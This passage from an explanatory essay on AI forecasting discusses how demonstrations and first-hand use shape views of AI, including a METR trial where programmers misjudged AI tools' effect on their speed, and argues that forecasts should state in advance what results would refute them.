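The evidence that demonstrations change people's views is suggestive but uncontrolled. After ChatGPT let millions of people try a language model, AI researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task 13 years sooner than they had previously predicted, and local officials in America became more worried about AI. Other events in the same period could explain part of both changes. First-hand experience can also mislead people. In a METR trial described in The Indian Express, programmers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20%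 faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR later estimated that newer tools probably made programmers about 20% faster.

Few forecasts state in advance what would refute them. Those that do allow other people to check their accuracy, as Cotra's published percentiles did in 2026, but there is no direct evidence that they persuade officials or the public. The students in LeClerc's road-salting game followed advice more often when they saw probabilities, but they could check those probabilities against 60 nights of weather.

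Such a forecast might have clarified the argument over GPT-5. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so with the trend at about 100 minutes, any result from 50 to 200 minutes would have been compatible with it. If METR had published that range before the release, Sacks and Krishnan could not easily have presented 137 minutes as a refutation, and people who expected faster progress could not have claimed it as proof. Because the range is so wide, one model can rarely settle such a dispute. For a useful test, the forecaster would have to name several future releases and say how many must miss the range, and in which direction, before they would give up the trend.
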